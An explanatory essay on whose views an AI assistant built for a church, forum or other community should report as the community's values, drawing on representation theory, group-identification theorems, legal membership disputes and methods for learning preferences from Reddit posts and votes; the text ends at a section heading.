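# Who speaks for a community when its members disagree about its values

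## What it means to speak for a community's values

Developers build AI assistants for particular communities, such as a church, a hobby forum, a profession or a political subculture. A community here is a set of people who share a practice, faith, interest or identity and recognise some norms in common. Because such an assistant answers questions in the community's name, it needs a source for what the community values. That source might be the most active posters, the moderators, scripture or a charter, the leaders, a majority of members, or the member asking the question. Each of these can act as a source of authority, meaning a person, body, text or count that people treat as settling what the community values. The choice of source largely determines the assistant's answer when members disagree, and makes little difference otherwise.

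For *Pop Quiz! Which One Is Catholic?*, the traditionalist Catholic website OnePeterFive asked several religious chatbots whether a person has a natural right to choose, express and propagate any religion, free from all government interference. Catholics have argued about this since 1965, when the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom that many traditionalists cannot reconcile with earlier papal teaching. Of the four chatbots that describe themselves as Catholic, three answered that the right exists within the limits of the common good. The fourth answered that it does not, and added that the state has a duty to protect the true religion.

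The site trimmed the answers and openly prefers the fourth, so its comparison should not be treated as a measurement. Still, each of the four printed answers amounts to "we believe", phrased as what some authority "affirms", "upholds" or "teaches", and none mentions that Catholics disagree. A Catholic who consulted only one of these chatbots would have no hint that another gives the opposite answer in the same confident tone.

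### What "we believe" could be reporting

A statement about a community's values could describe its discourse, meaning what people actually post, say and circulate. It could describe what members reward, as shown by acceptance signals such as upvotes, replies, or moderators leaving a post up. Or it could describe endorsed values, the standards that members would affirm as the community's own if they thought about it carefully.

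Imagine a climbing forum where a newcomer asks the forum's assistant what members think of soloing, or climbing alone without a rope. Most posts on the subject warn against it, but the posts with the most upvotes, year after year, are photographs of people doing it. If the members discussed it for an afternoon, including the many who never post or vote, most would agree that experienced adults may take the risk but nobody should encourage a beginner to try. The assistant could accurately summarize the posts by saying that members believe soloing is wrong. It could also accurately summarize the upvotes by saying that they believe soloing is the high point of the sport, which could get the newcomer killed. Neither answer reports what the members endorse, which is the view most of them would reach after discussion.

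In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) propose a way of training models on what a community accepts, but warn against reading acceptance as endorsement or consent. They write that what survives on a forum depends partly on power, the platform's design and how the community governs itself, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part.

Endorsed values, the ones members would affirm on reflection, are much harder to collect than posts and votes, which platforms log automatically. Someone has to ask members about them, and the result will depend on whom they ask, how they word the question and how long people have to think. A developer short of time or money will probably use discourse or acceptance instead and call the result the community's values.

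### Four routes into a model

The most basic way for a community's values to enter a language model is through its training text. A model learns by predicting the next word across a large body of writing, and a developer can continue this training on a community's own archive so that the model picks up the community's vocabulary, habits and opinions. Members influence the model roughly in proportion to how much they have written, so this route usually serves the most active posters and leaves out members who only read. Scripture and charters also enter through training text, as does everything that outsiders, including hostile ones, have written about the community.

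Preference data record which of two or more answers people judged better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second model. The influence belongs to whoever judges the answers, which can be hired raters, a panel of members, or voters. For example, the Stanford Human Preferences benchmark, which Gerard and Volkova use to test their method, takes its comparisons from votes on Reddit. Majority views usually enter a model through preference data, because training combines many people's judgements into one score.

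Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model itself unchanged. The software searches a chosen library for passages relevant to a question, and the model composes its answer from them. Canonical texts (the writings a community treats as binding or defining) and official documents mostly reach the model this way. Magisterium AI, a Catholic assistant, draws on more than 5,700 documents of church teaching and over 2,300 works of theology and philosophy, according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024). AskCathy, an assistant for the Episcopal Church, has a smaller library. SSRC's *Remembering Artificial Intelligence* describes it as including over 1,000 pages from the church's website, the Book of Common Prayer and authorised publications. The people who choose the texts hold the power here, but a well-stocked library does not guarantee a current answer. When Catholic News Service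 asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, Magisterium AI answered "no", although the Vatican had recently allowed priests to judge when such a blessing could be appropriate.

Written instructions are directions in ordinary language about how the model should behave. A developer can attach them to every conversation, often where the user can't see them, or build them into training. Anthropic does the latter with what it calls Claude's constitution. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains that the company trains its chatbot to criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. Moderators' rules and leaders' official positions work well as written instructions because they are already short statements that someone can paste in. Individual members can also write their own instructions if the product allows it.

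Most working assistants mix the routes. AskCathy places its Episcopal library on top of ChatGPT, so the text, raters and instructions that OpenAI chose still shape its answers, and a user cannot see which of them produced a given sentence. The Western Journal's *Ask Church's AI Chat Bot About LGBT Issues*, a column hostile to the Episcopal Church, includes transcripts of two AskCathy answers to the same question. An editor asked whether the Bible allows sex between men, and the columnist asked again several weeks later. Both answers quoted Leviticus and noted that interpretations vary. The first also cited the General Convention, the church's governing body, and the church's recognition of same-sex marriages, but the second left these out and suggested talking to a member of the clergy or a theologian. The columnist could not tell whether the developers had changed something or the model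 had simply answered differently.

### Standards for anyone who speaks for others

Political theorists debated who may speak for whom long before chatbots existed, and their standards carry over fairly well. The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin observed that people use "representation" in several senses, most of which have their own test of a good representative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarizes four views. The formalistic view concerns how representatives got their position and whether the represented can punish them. The descriptive view concerns how closely representatives resemble the represented, the symbolic view whether the represented accept them, and the substantive view whether their actions serve the represented. Pitkin thought some disagreements about representatives would ease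 if people specified which view they meant.

Authorisation concerns who agreed to the arrangement. A synod might commission an assistant, or a forum might vote for one. On Pitkin's analysis, this shows that the speaker holds the position legitimately, but not that the speaker fills it well; an elected representative can still misjudge what voters want. In *Speaking for Others* (2024), Wendy Salkin argues that someone who speaks for a group without being elected or chosen by another regular procedure needs the group's authorisation before making concessions on its behalf. By that reasoning, an assistant that nobody authorised may pass on information about a community but may not concede to an outsider that "we" no longer insist on some practice.

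Accountability concerns what members can do when they object. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge separates two meanings of the word: explaining one's actions and facing a penalty for them. Community assistants can explain their answers passably. Matthew Sanders, whose company makes Magisterium AI, told a forum in Rome that his team designed it to show users which documents an answer draws on. But members have few ways to impose a penalty. "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected," Salkin writes. A parishioner who thinks the assistant has the faith wrong can do little more than complain to the company or stop using the product.

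Accuracy concerns whether the statement matches members' views. One of Salkin's examples is Benjamin Netanyahu, who in 2015 presented himself as the emissary of the entire Jewish people while opposing the nuclear deal with Iran. A critic she quotes replied that 52 percent of American Jews supported the diplomacy.

There is a serious case that this test is less plainly factual than it looks. In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) describes representation as a maker offering an audience a subject that stands for an object, which in turn relates to a referent. In the Catholic case, the developer is the maker, the chatbot is the subject, actual Catholics are the referent, and the people typing questions are the audience. The object is "the Church" as the answer portrays it, and for Saward such a portrait is no closer to being the constituency than a Rembrandt self-portrait was to being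 Rembrandt. He criticizes Pitkin for treating the represented as already known. He argues that representatives have to read interests into a constituency more than they read them off it, so the people represented can always dispute the claim. In *What's going on in representation?* he advises asking what those people make of the claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims about themselves.

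Even if every portrait of a community is a construction, it can still be judged partly by its accuracy. Fossen, in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, distinguishes acting for others from portraying them as something. Someone who says "Most members of this forum oppose soloing" is only portraying the members, and a decent survey could show the claim to be false. Someone who says "We oppose soloing" is also taking a position for them, and a survey result alone doesn't give the speaker the authority to do that. Saward is probably right that no body of facts settles what a community stands for, but facts can still show that a portrait of its members is wrong.

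The last standard is how the speaker treats dissent, which even an accurate speaker can fail. If 70 percent of members hold a view, a speaker who says "we believe it" describes most of them correctly but leaves out the rest. Salkin takes an example from the historian Barbara Ransby. The founders of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, a leading organisation of the American civil rights movement, concentrated on voting rights and on dignified treatment in public places, including buses, though many Black sharecroppers could barely afford the bus fare. Because the public took the organisation to speak for Black southerners as a whole, the interests of the poorest risked going unexpressed, and the emphasis on middle-class concerns could deepen the imbalance between poor and middle-class Black southerners.

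In a summary of the book, Salkin says such spokespeople owe it to the people they represent to consult them, be transparent with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She argues for these duties in the case of oppressed and marginalised groups because they help correct for the unequal relationship between spokesperson and group. The same reasoning seems to apply to any assistant that speaks for thousands of people who did not help build it.

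### Spokespeople nobody chose

The standards apply only when someone is already speaking for the group. On Salkin's account, an audience gives a person that role by treating her as the group's representative. Suppose a woman goes to a city council meeting to complain on her own behalf. If the council members treat her complaint as the neighbourhood's, they make her its representative at that meeting, whether or not she intended it or anyone on her street agreed.

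An audience can make someone a group's spokesperson, which Salkin calls audience conferral, by attributing the person's words to the group, treating the person as a credible source on what the group wants, relying on the person's testimony about it, or inviting the person to stand in for the group. Booker T. Washington became a spokesman for Black Americans in this way. In an 1895 speech, he promised white southerners the "patient, sympathetic help of my race". Black Americans had not elected him, but President Theodore Roosevelt treated him as speaking for them, and so did W. E. B. Du Bois, one of his persistent critics. Conferral gives the spokesperson power over what the audience believes about the group, but it does not mean the group has given its permission.

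A model's developer is an audience in this sense. A developer who trains an assistant on a forum's archive attributes the words of the most frequent posters to the whole forum. One who asks the moderators what members want and builds the answer into the assistant relies on the moderators' testimony. Developers also issue invitations, sometimes casually. According to Scientific American, when Anthropic consulted religious thinkers about Claude, one of them was invited through a friend of a friend. People who acquire influence in these ways may not want it or even know about it. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, calls them unwilling and unwitting representatives. A member whose ten-year-old posts now shape a forum's assistant is a clear example of an unwitting one.

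Salkin also puts duties on audiences. Before treating someone as speaking for a group, an audience should have concluded that the person is willing and plausibly knows enough, that the group has authorised the person or would, and that no standing objection remains unanswered. She admits these conditions are difficult to meet. A developer who downloads an archive without asking anyone can hardly claim to have established willingness or authorisation.

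Users are another audience, and a member who takes an assistant's answer as what the church believes makes the assistant a spokesperson too. Salkin's theory is about people and groups, and a chatbot cannot owe anyone consultation, so the duties more sensibly fall on whoever built it. AskCathy's developers disclaim the role, and Religion News Service quotes one of them denying that the chatbot is the "end-all be-all of authority". On Salkin's account, the disclaimer cannot settle the matter, because the role depends on how the audience behaves, regardless of what the speaker intends.

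One advantage of informal representation over a legislature with a fixed number of seats is that any number of people may speak for a group. Rivals can contest each other's claims, as the four Catholic chatbots in effect do, and sometimes show that one group is better described as two. But audiences have limited attention, and Salkin warns that a spokesperson who captures it may displace more suitable ones. An assistant on a denomination's own website is well placed to displace others in this way.

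Deciding who has standing to object is also harder than it sounds. A legislative district has a definite membership, which Salkin counts among the marks of formal representation. But a developer who wants to know whether "we believe" is accurate for a forum has to decide whether the "we" includes account holders, silent readers and people who left in anger.

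## Deciding who counts as a member

A developer who wants an assistant to report what members believe first needs a list of members, whether to survey them or to hold a vote. For upvotes, the list is everyone with an account on the platform. Leaders and moderators also depend on a list if their claim to speak for the community rests on members having chosen or accepted them. A developer who relies on scripture or a charter doesn't need a list until someone asks who has to accept the text.

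Members often disagree about who belongs, because an easy way to win an argument about a community's values is to claim that the other side isn't part of it. Traditionalists in a church may call reformers false believers, and the reformers may reply that the traditionalists have effectively left. On the climbing forum, people who climb outdoors might say that those who only use indoor walls aren't real climbers. If the indoor climbers want to ban photographs of soloing, the claim that most members want the ban could be true only if they are counted as members.

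### Turning opinions about membership into a list

In social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one, the formal version of this problem is called group identification. It goes back to Kasher and Rubinstein's *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), where J stands for any disputed identity. They mention that somebody has to decide who is a Sikh if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, and who is a Jew in order to apply Israel's Law of Return.

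In their model, each person in a society names everyone they consider a J, possibly including themselves, and a rule turns all these opinions into a single membership. Kasher and Rubinstein set five conditions for the rule:

- Consensus: if everyone agrees that a person is a J, the person is in, and if everyone agrees that the person is not, the person is out.
- Symmetry: if two people hold matching views, about themselves and each other as well as about everyone else, and the others view them alike, the rule treats both the same way.
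- Monotonicity: a member never loses membership because somebody who denied it comes to accept it, and a non-member never gains it because somebody stops accepting it.
- Independence: whether a person is in depends only on people's opinions of that person and on which other people are in.
- The liberal principle: if at least one person claims to be a J, the rule can't conclude that nobody is, and if at least one person denies being a J, it can't conclude that everybody is.

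Only self-identification meets all five. The members are exactly the people who say they are members.

This result is surprisingly strong, since the liberal principle only rules out two extreme outcomes. The proof starts by supposing that a rule leaves out Ana, who claims membership. By monotonicity, the rule would still leave her out in a situation where nobody else accepted her. In a second situation, Ana and the people the rule admitted in the first each name only themselves, and everyone else names nobody. Consensus keeps everyone else out. Symmetry requires the rule to treat Ana and the previously admitted people alike, and the liberal principle forbids it to exclude them all, so it must admit Ana. But in both situations Ana is the only person who names her, and the other members are the same. Independence therefore requires the rule to treat her the same way in both, which contradicts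 its excluding her in the first and admitting her in the second.

Other work partly supports the result. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"* shows that three of the five conditions are enough, and Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, derives self-identification from a different set of conditions. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems*, replaced the liberal principle with other limits on who may influence what. Some replacements led to different rules, and one left no possible rule.

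Kasher and Rubinstein call the analysis a purely logical exercise and deny that it necessarily supports self-identification. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion can look for a condition to reject. They suggest looking at self-determination, some of which fairness seems to require in political groups but not in professional ones. For example, a nurses' forum that checks licences does no injustice to someone who feels like a nurse but has no licence.

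Kasher had earlier proposed a procedure that drops the liberal principle. It starts with the people everyone accepts, adds anyone accepted by someone already on the list, and repeats until the list stops growing. This sounds reasonable for a close-knit group, but on an open forum a single troll who rejects everybody would leave the list empty.

In a slightly different version of the question, everyone agrees that some people are members and some are not, and the rule must preserve that agreement. If the rule must also respect consensus about each person, and judge each person only by opinions about that person, Kasher and Rubinstein show that the only possible rules are dictatorships, in which one person's list becomes everyone's. Majority voting fails because if three people each name a different pair among themselves, all three are admitted, even though they agree that someone should be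 left out.

They also consider sorting people into any number of groups, which is closer to a community splitting into factions. A rule that respects consensus and judges each pair of people separately must then be an oligarchy, meaning that it puts two people together only if everyone in some fixed inner circle agrees that they belong together. People can agree that two others belong together but disagree about what they are, since some may consider both to be Js while others consider both to be "fake Js".

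### Requiring other people's agreement

Many communities use a rule between accepting every claim to membership and putting every claim to a majority vote. A club might ask an applicant for two sponsors. Samet and Schmeidler studied such rules in *Between Liberalism and Democracy* (1998) and called them consent rules in the version published in 2003.

A consent rule has two thresholds, s and t. A person who claims membership is a member if at least s people, including that person, agree. A person who disclaims membership is not a member if at least t people, including that person, agree. Setting both thresholds to 1 gives self-identification. Raising s makes it harder to join, and raising t makes it harder to leave. The 1998 paper covers the case where the two thresholds are equal, with a maximum of half the population plus one. At that maximum the rule becomes majority voting, although in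 an even-numbered population the person's own opinion no longer affects the result.

Samet and Schmeidler also require that s + t be at most n + 2, where n is the number of people. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How hard is it to control a group?*, explain that monotonicity depends on this limit. Suppose there are 100 people and both thresholds are 60, so their sum of 120 exceeds the limit of 102. Fifty people consider Ben a member, but he and the other 49 do not. Since 50 people are too few for his disclaimer to take effect, he is a member. If Ben then changes his mind, 51 people consider him a member, which is too few for his claim to take effect, so he loses his membership even though one more person supports it.

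The choice of s can decide a dispute about values. Suppose 100 people use the climbing forum and all claim to be members. Of these, 52 support a reform, such as the ban on soloing photographs, and 48 oppose it. Ten of the reformers climb only indoors, and each is recognised as a member by only 40 people, including themselves. Everyone else is recognised by at least 50. With s = 1, all 100 people count and the reform wins by 52 to 48. With s = 50, the ten are excluded and it loses by 42 to 48, although nobody has changed their mind. The result flips between s = 40 and s = 41, and it is hard to think of a principled reason for preferring one to the other.

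The opponents could not have done this alone. If only the 48 of them had refused to recognise the ten, each of the ten would still have had 52 supporters, so at least 12 reformers must have refused as well. But the majority could exclude the minority without help. If all 52 reformers refused to recognise the opponents, each opponent would have at most 48 supporters and would be excluded. Reform would then win 52 to 0, and an assistant could report, correctly according to this list, that members support the ban unanimously.

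One natural response is that members should decide who the members are and outsiders should have no say. Samet and Schmeidler formalize this as the condition that, once a rule has produced a list of members, changing outsiders' opinions about the people on it must not change the list. They prove that only self-identification satisfies this condition along with monotonicity, a strict form of independence, and a requirement that asking who is in and asking who is out produce the same division. Under these conditions, a group can define itself only by letting each person decide whether they belong.

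The proof relies heavily on independence, which Samet and Schmeidler acknowledge is inconsistent with letting a trusted few judge everybody else. Many churches and clubs do that, so the theorem is weak evidence that they ought to accept anyone who claims to belong. It does show that "let the members decide" is incomplete until somebody specifies which members decide and by what procedure.

The formal work also takes the original 100 people as given. Every rule here starts with a fixed set of people whose opinions count, and choosing that set already decides who has standing. A developer who limits the set to recognised members has assumed an answer to the question of who counts as a member, while leaving it open lets in anyone who turns up.

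### Two legal disputes about belonging

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) concerned a tribe in New Mexico with about 1,350 members. In 1939, its council adopted a rule that granted membership to the children of men who married outside the tribe but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man two years later. Their children grew up on the reservation and stayed there as adults, but they could not vote in tribal elections or hold secular office. If their mother died, they would have no right to remain on the reservation or inherit her home. Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which requires tribes to give everyone within their jurisdiction the equal protection of their laws.

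The trial court found that Audrey and others like her spoke the tribe's language (Tewa), took part in tribal life, and were culturally Santa Claran for all practical purposes. It still upheld the rule, reasoning that the people of Santa Clara should decide which traditional values to preserve, and that overriding their decision would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". The appeals court disagreed. It noted that the rule was fairly recent and thought it did not rationally identify the people who were emotionally and culturally Santa Claran.

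The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without deciding whether the rule was fair. It held that the Act did not allow this kind of civil suit in federal court, where Congress had provided only for challenges to detention, and that tribal institutions were available to enforce the Act's other guarantees. That remedy looks fairly weak, because the Pueblo's constitution gave judicial authority to the tribal council, which had adopted the rule, according to a footnote in the opinion (reproduced on Justia). Leaving membership to the Pueblo meant leaving it to the Pueblo's existing institutions, which Audrey Martinez had no vote in choosing.

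The UN Human Rights Committee's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981) involved a similar distinction between men and women, but Canada's parliament had made the rule. Sandra Lovelace was born and registered as a Maliseet Indian and lived on the Tobique Reserve. The Indian Act took away her status when she married a non-Indian man in 1970, though a man who married a non-Indian woman kept his. After the marriage broke up, she returned to the reserve with her children but had no legal right to live there.

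The community was divided. The band council gave registered Indians priority for housing and had not agreed to give her a new house, while dissident members threatened to use force to stop any attempt to remove her. Canada admitted that the law needed reform, but argued that it had to define who was an Indian to protect reserve land and that Indians themselves disagreed about equal rights.

The Committee, which considers complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, distinguished legal status from belonging to a community. It held that people born and brought up on a reserve, who have kept ties with the community and wish to maintain them, must normally count as belonging to the minority. Lovelace still belonged despite a few years' absence during her marriage. Because no such community existed outside Tobique, denying her the right to live there interfered with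 her right to enjoy her culture with other members. The Committee accepted that Canada could restrict residence on reserves, but found this restriction neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the tribe's identity. Having found a breach of her cultural rights, it did not rule separately on sex discrimination, although one member, Nejib Bouziri, wrote that he would have.

This test combines the person's wishes with facts about their birth, upbringing and ties. Unlike a consent rule, it does not count how many neighbours approve. Audrey Martinez would probably have passed it. The two decisions don't contradict each other, though, because the Supreme Court decided who could hear a challenge to a tribe's own rule, while the Committee decided whether a state had violated a person's right. How far a group may override its own minorities is a further question.

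*Santa Clara Pueblo* supports an assistant's developer deferring to a community's own membership rule, at least where the community has institutions that can make one. *Lovelace* illustrates the risk of outsiders writing the rule. A developer who decides that only accounts with 50 posts are members is acting more like the Canadian parliament than the Pueblo's council. The Committee's distinction between status and belonging also suggests that different purposes can call for different membership lists. For instance, a church might let only confirmed members vote on its official position, but an assistant describing how the church's people live should probably include those who attend every week without being confirmed.

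### People whom online data miscounts

Asking people directly doesn't end arguments about who is a member. Craven (2023) notes that national censuses and large social surveys sometimes record only what people call themselves, and that critics then deny that the totals show who is "really" in a category. Online, a developer often lacks even these self-descriptions. Applying a consent rule in full would mean collecting each person's opinion of everyone's membership, including their own, or 10,000 opinions for a forum of 100 people and 2.5 billion for a forum of 50,000. In practice, developers use account records and activity logs instead.

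This substitution hurts silent readers most. Someone who has read a forum every day for ten years may consider herself a member and follow its norms more closely than many who post, but she leaves no posts or votes. Self-identification would include her if anyone asked her. Even a threshold of five supporters would probably exclude her, because nobody knows she exists. Leaving out silent readers could also distort the picture of members' values, since people with minority views may be especially likely to stay silent.

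Including former members and leaving them out can both cause errors. An archive still contains their posts and votes, so a model trained on it may give a lot of weight to people who now reject the community. A survey of current members leaves them out, and if they left because of a disagreement, the community will look more united than it was. Under a consent rule, t = 1 lets people leave by saying so, but many stop logging in without saying anything. As *Lovelace* illustrates, some of them will want to come back and will not think they ever stopped belonging.

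Newcomers are hard to classify because nobody has had time to recognise them. A waiting period is a common-sense solution, but it can decide a dispute, as s did in the example. If most of the people who joined this year favour reform, requiring a year's membership excludes them from the count without anyone having to argue that they are wrong.

A waiting period does help against hostile visitors, who come from elsewhere to mock a community or swing a vote. A higher s also helps while the visitors are few, but a large enough group can vouch for one another. Yang and Dimitrov analyse a subtler tactic, in which someone adds people to change the status of those already there. Suppose ten new accounts join the 100-person forum while s stays at 50, and all ten recognise the ten excluded reformers. Each of those reformers now has 50 supporters and becomes a member, so reform wins again by 52 to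 48. The new accounts need not qualify as members themselves, because the rule counts recognition from everyone, including non-members. Yang and Dimitrov show that working out whom to add is computationally hard in general but manageable when the aim is to get only a few people in, so the difficulty offers little protection.

Self-identification prevents that trick, because nobody's status depends on anyone else's opinion. But it allows an easier one, in which the ten accounts claim membership and vote. If they oppose the reform, it loses by 52 to 58. Automation makes both tricks easier, since one person can run all ten accounts. A bot has no standing under any sensible definition of membership, but a consent rule cannot identify bots, because it relies only on claims and opinions. Somebody has to remove them before the count, and a losing faction has good reason to say that the other side's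 supporters are bots.

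## The most active participants: learning values from posts and votes

A developer who does not choose anyone to speak for a community will usually train the assistant on whatever members have posted, perhaps giving extra weight to posts that other members liked. This makes the most active participants the source of authority, even if nobody intended it.

On Reddit, 20 percent of the people who comment in a given month write 84 percent of the comments, and about half comment only once, according to *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025). These figures leave out people who only read. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), which studies comments on news articles, cites a rule of thumb that about 90 percent of users never contribute. If that held on Reddit, roughly 2 percent of users would write 84 percent of the comments.

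Larger communities don't seem to have many more regulars. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024) counted the people who wrote at least 16 comments over eight weeks in each of 72 subreddits, and the numbers were fairly similar however many subscribers a subreddit had. For example, r/MadeMeSmile and r/neoliberal each had about 2,000. Two thousand people would be 2 percent of a forum with 100,000 members but only 0.02 percent of one with 10 million.

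### Turning an archive into preferences

Training a model on an archive teaches it to write like the members, but doesn't tell it which replies they thought were good. Density-guided response optimization, the method that Gerard and Volkova propose, tries to recover those preferences without asking anyone to compare answers. It assumes that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another, so a new reply that resembles many accepted ones is probably acceptable too. The procedure has six steps:

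1. Collect past exchanges, each consisting of a context (such as a question) and a reply that the community accepted, meaning that it stayed up, drew engagement, or both.
2. Convert every context and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar texts close together.
3. Given a new context, find the 150 past contexts closest to it and take the replies that members gave there.
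4. Embed a candidate reply to the new context and estimate how densely the accepted replies lie around it.
5. Do the same for another candidate, then label the one in the denser region "preferred" and the other "dispreferred".
6. Repeat this for many contexts and train the model on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimization, as if people had judged them.

In plain notation, the density around a candidate x in a context h is:

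density(x, given h) = (1/k) × [K(x, x₁) + K(x, x₂) + … + K(x, xₖ)]

where K(x, xⱼ) = exp(−distance(x, xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the accepted replies from the k closest contexts, with k = 150. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance, and Gerard and Volkova set it from the median distance between points. An accepted reply in the same position as the candidate contributes 1 to the sum, one that is one bandwidth away contributes 0.61, and one that is three bandwidths away contributes 0.01. The paper uses the logarithm of the density, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

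The third step matters because a community's norms depend on the subject. A joke that suits a thread about bad hotel coffee may be cruel in one about a climber's death. When Gerard and Volkova compared candidates with 1,000 random replies from the whole subreddit, accuracy in r/asksciencefiction fell from 65 percent to 49 percent, which is no better than guessing.

### How well density predicts votes

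Gerard and Volkova tested the method on pairs of Reddit replies with known voting results. They hid the votes, estimated the density around each reply, and predicted that the one in the denser region had won. For comparison, they also tested a supervised model trained on the votes.

| Subreddit | Density method | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 72% | 74% |
| r/askhr | 71% | 75% |
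| r/asksciencefiction | 65% | 72% |
| r/asksocialscience | 64% | 80% |
| r/changemyview | 61% | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 57% | 72% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The density method does surprisingly well given that it uses no votes, although its gap to the supervised model ranges from 2 to 16 points. Gerard and Volkova also trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on pairs chosen by density. They report that it reached a substantial fraction of the accuracy of the same model trained on real votes.

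In these tests, the pool of past replies included those that had lost earlier votes as well as those that had won. The method therefore measured how typical a reply was of everything members had posted, and voters usually, but not overwhelmingly, favoured the more typical of two replies. This is useful for learning what an answer on r/askhistorians looks like, but less so for deciding what historians ought to value, since a typical reply may not be a good one.

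The most important result for a divided community is that the method predicts members' preferences more accurately when voters agree more. Gerard and Volkova sorted the pairs by how lopsided the vote was and found a correlation of 0.48 between agreement and accuracy across all seven subreddits (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfectly consistent one). The correlation reached 0.90 in r/asksciencefiction. In three subreddits, including r/changemyview, it was weaker and could have been due to chance, perhaps because the samples were small.

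Disputes about values often produce close votes, although votes can also be close for other reasons, as when two bread recipes get similar scores because both are good. The method is least reliable at identifying which reply members prefer when the vote is close. It still labels one reply in every pair as preferred and the other as dispreferred, and the training doesn't record how doubtful that choice was.

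Suppose a newcomer asks the climbing forum about soloing, and the 150 closest contexts contain 100 replies that condemn it and 50 that defend it. For simplicity, assume that all the replies on each side share a single position, and that the two positions are four bandwidths apart. The formula then gives a candidate that condemns soloing a density of 0.67 and one that defends it 0.33. An answer explaining both views might land halfway between them, where the density is only 0.14. The model would learn to condemn soloing, and to prefer taking either side over describing the disagreement.

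With a bandwidth four times as wide, the halfway answer would win by 0.88 to 0.87. A real archive would be much messier, and nobody knows in advance where a balanced answer would land. Still, a technical setting that no member has heard of could determine whether the assistant takes a side.

Gerard and Volkova advise against relying on the method in communities that are small, polarised or changing quickly, where they think explicit human supervision is still needed. They also warn that the model affects marginalised members, silent readers and people who have left, although these groups contribute nothing to the signal it learns from. Coordinated voting could distort that signal too, so the ten hostile accounts that could swing a membership count could also change what an assistant learns.

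### Communities without preference data

The method is meant for communities where nobody has collected comparisons between answers. Gerard and Volkova applied it to eating-disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and to groups that document armed conflict on VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook. The signs of acceptance varied by platform and included upvotes, likes, reposts and whether a thread continued after a reply.

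Three commercial language models compared answers from differently trained versions of Pythia-2.8B for relevance and for authenticity, meaning whether an answer had the community's tone and framing. The density-trained version beat the original model in 72 to 81 percent of comparisons, and beat a version that was given examples of community replies in its prompt in 60 to 66 percent.

Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the same community's text was much smaller, at 54 to 58 percent in the paper's table. For the eating-disorder groups on Reddit, the figure is 53.8 percent in the table but 58.8 percent in the text. If the table is right, most of the improvement for these groups came from training on the community's writing, and fairly little came from estimating the community's preferences.

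The answers were also judged by language models rather than by community members. On 200 examples, the models matched the majority view of three subject experts 78 percent of the time, but the experts agreed with each other only moderately. Neither the models nor the experts could establish what members would endorse. An answer can sound like an eating-disorder forum and still encourage someone to starve, and Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces harmful norms along with helpful ones.

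The method's ranking can also be essentially arbitrary when neither candidate resembles anything members would say in that context. In one thread about semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own versions, a member had replied that nobody could guarantee its safety. The method compared two machine-written candidates, one asking whether there was a shortage and the other defining the keto diet, and ranked the definition higher.

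### Learning directly from votes

Where votes exist, a developer can train a model to predict them. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits covering games, science, questions and answers, advice, and politics. It labelled a comment as valued if its score (upvotes minus downvotes) was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit, and as low if it was below the 70th. It discarded the comments in between and used equal numbers of valued and low comments. The models had to classify comments written by members, whereas CommunityBench, a separate benchmark, tests answers the models write themselves.

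The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen low one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best trained models, each fitted to a single subreddit, averaged 0.74. The best result from prompting a general-purpose model was 0.62, from GPT-4o when given the subreddit's description and the comment being replied to.

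With basic prompts, the general-purpose models applied a general idea of quality that the communities didn't share, and they missed more than 80 percent of the valued comments. They tended to reject short, profane or joking comments as low-effort and did not recognise gaming communities' in-jokes. On r/AskHistorians they made the opposite mistake, approving comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

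The gap may be smaller than it looks. The prompted models could only answer yes or no, which limits how finely they can rank comments and probably lowers their AUROC. They are also old, and Goyal and colleagues accept that newer ones might do better. But even a very capable model would find it hard to guess a subreddit's in-jokes from a one-paragraph description, so training on local examples will probably keep some advantage.

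Even 0.74 is a modest result, and the task is easier than the one an assistant faces. Because the benchmark leaves out the middle of the distribution, a model only has to separate the most popular comments from fairly unremarkable ones. The data describe communities as they were a decade ago, from May 2016 to February 2017. They also exclude comments that moderators removed, so the voters' apparent preferences partly reflect the moderators' choices. Scores also depend on when someone posted the comment, how visible it was, and whether others had already upvoted it.

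Politics was the easiest of the five subjects to predict and science the hardest. This may be because voters in political subreddits reward people for saying what the community already believes, which is easy to learn. If so, high accuracy on a political forum would be weak evidence that the model had understood the members' considered views.

### What an upvote means

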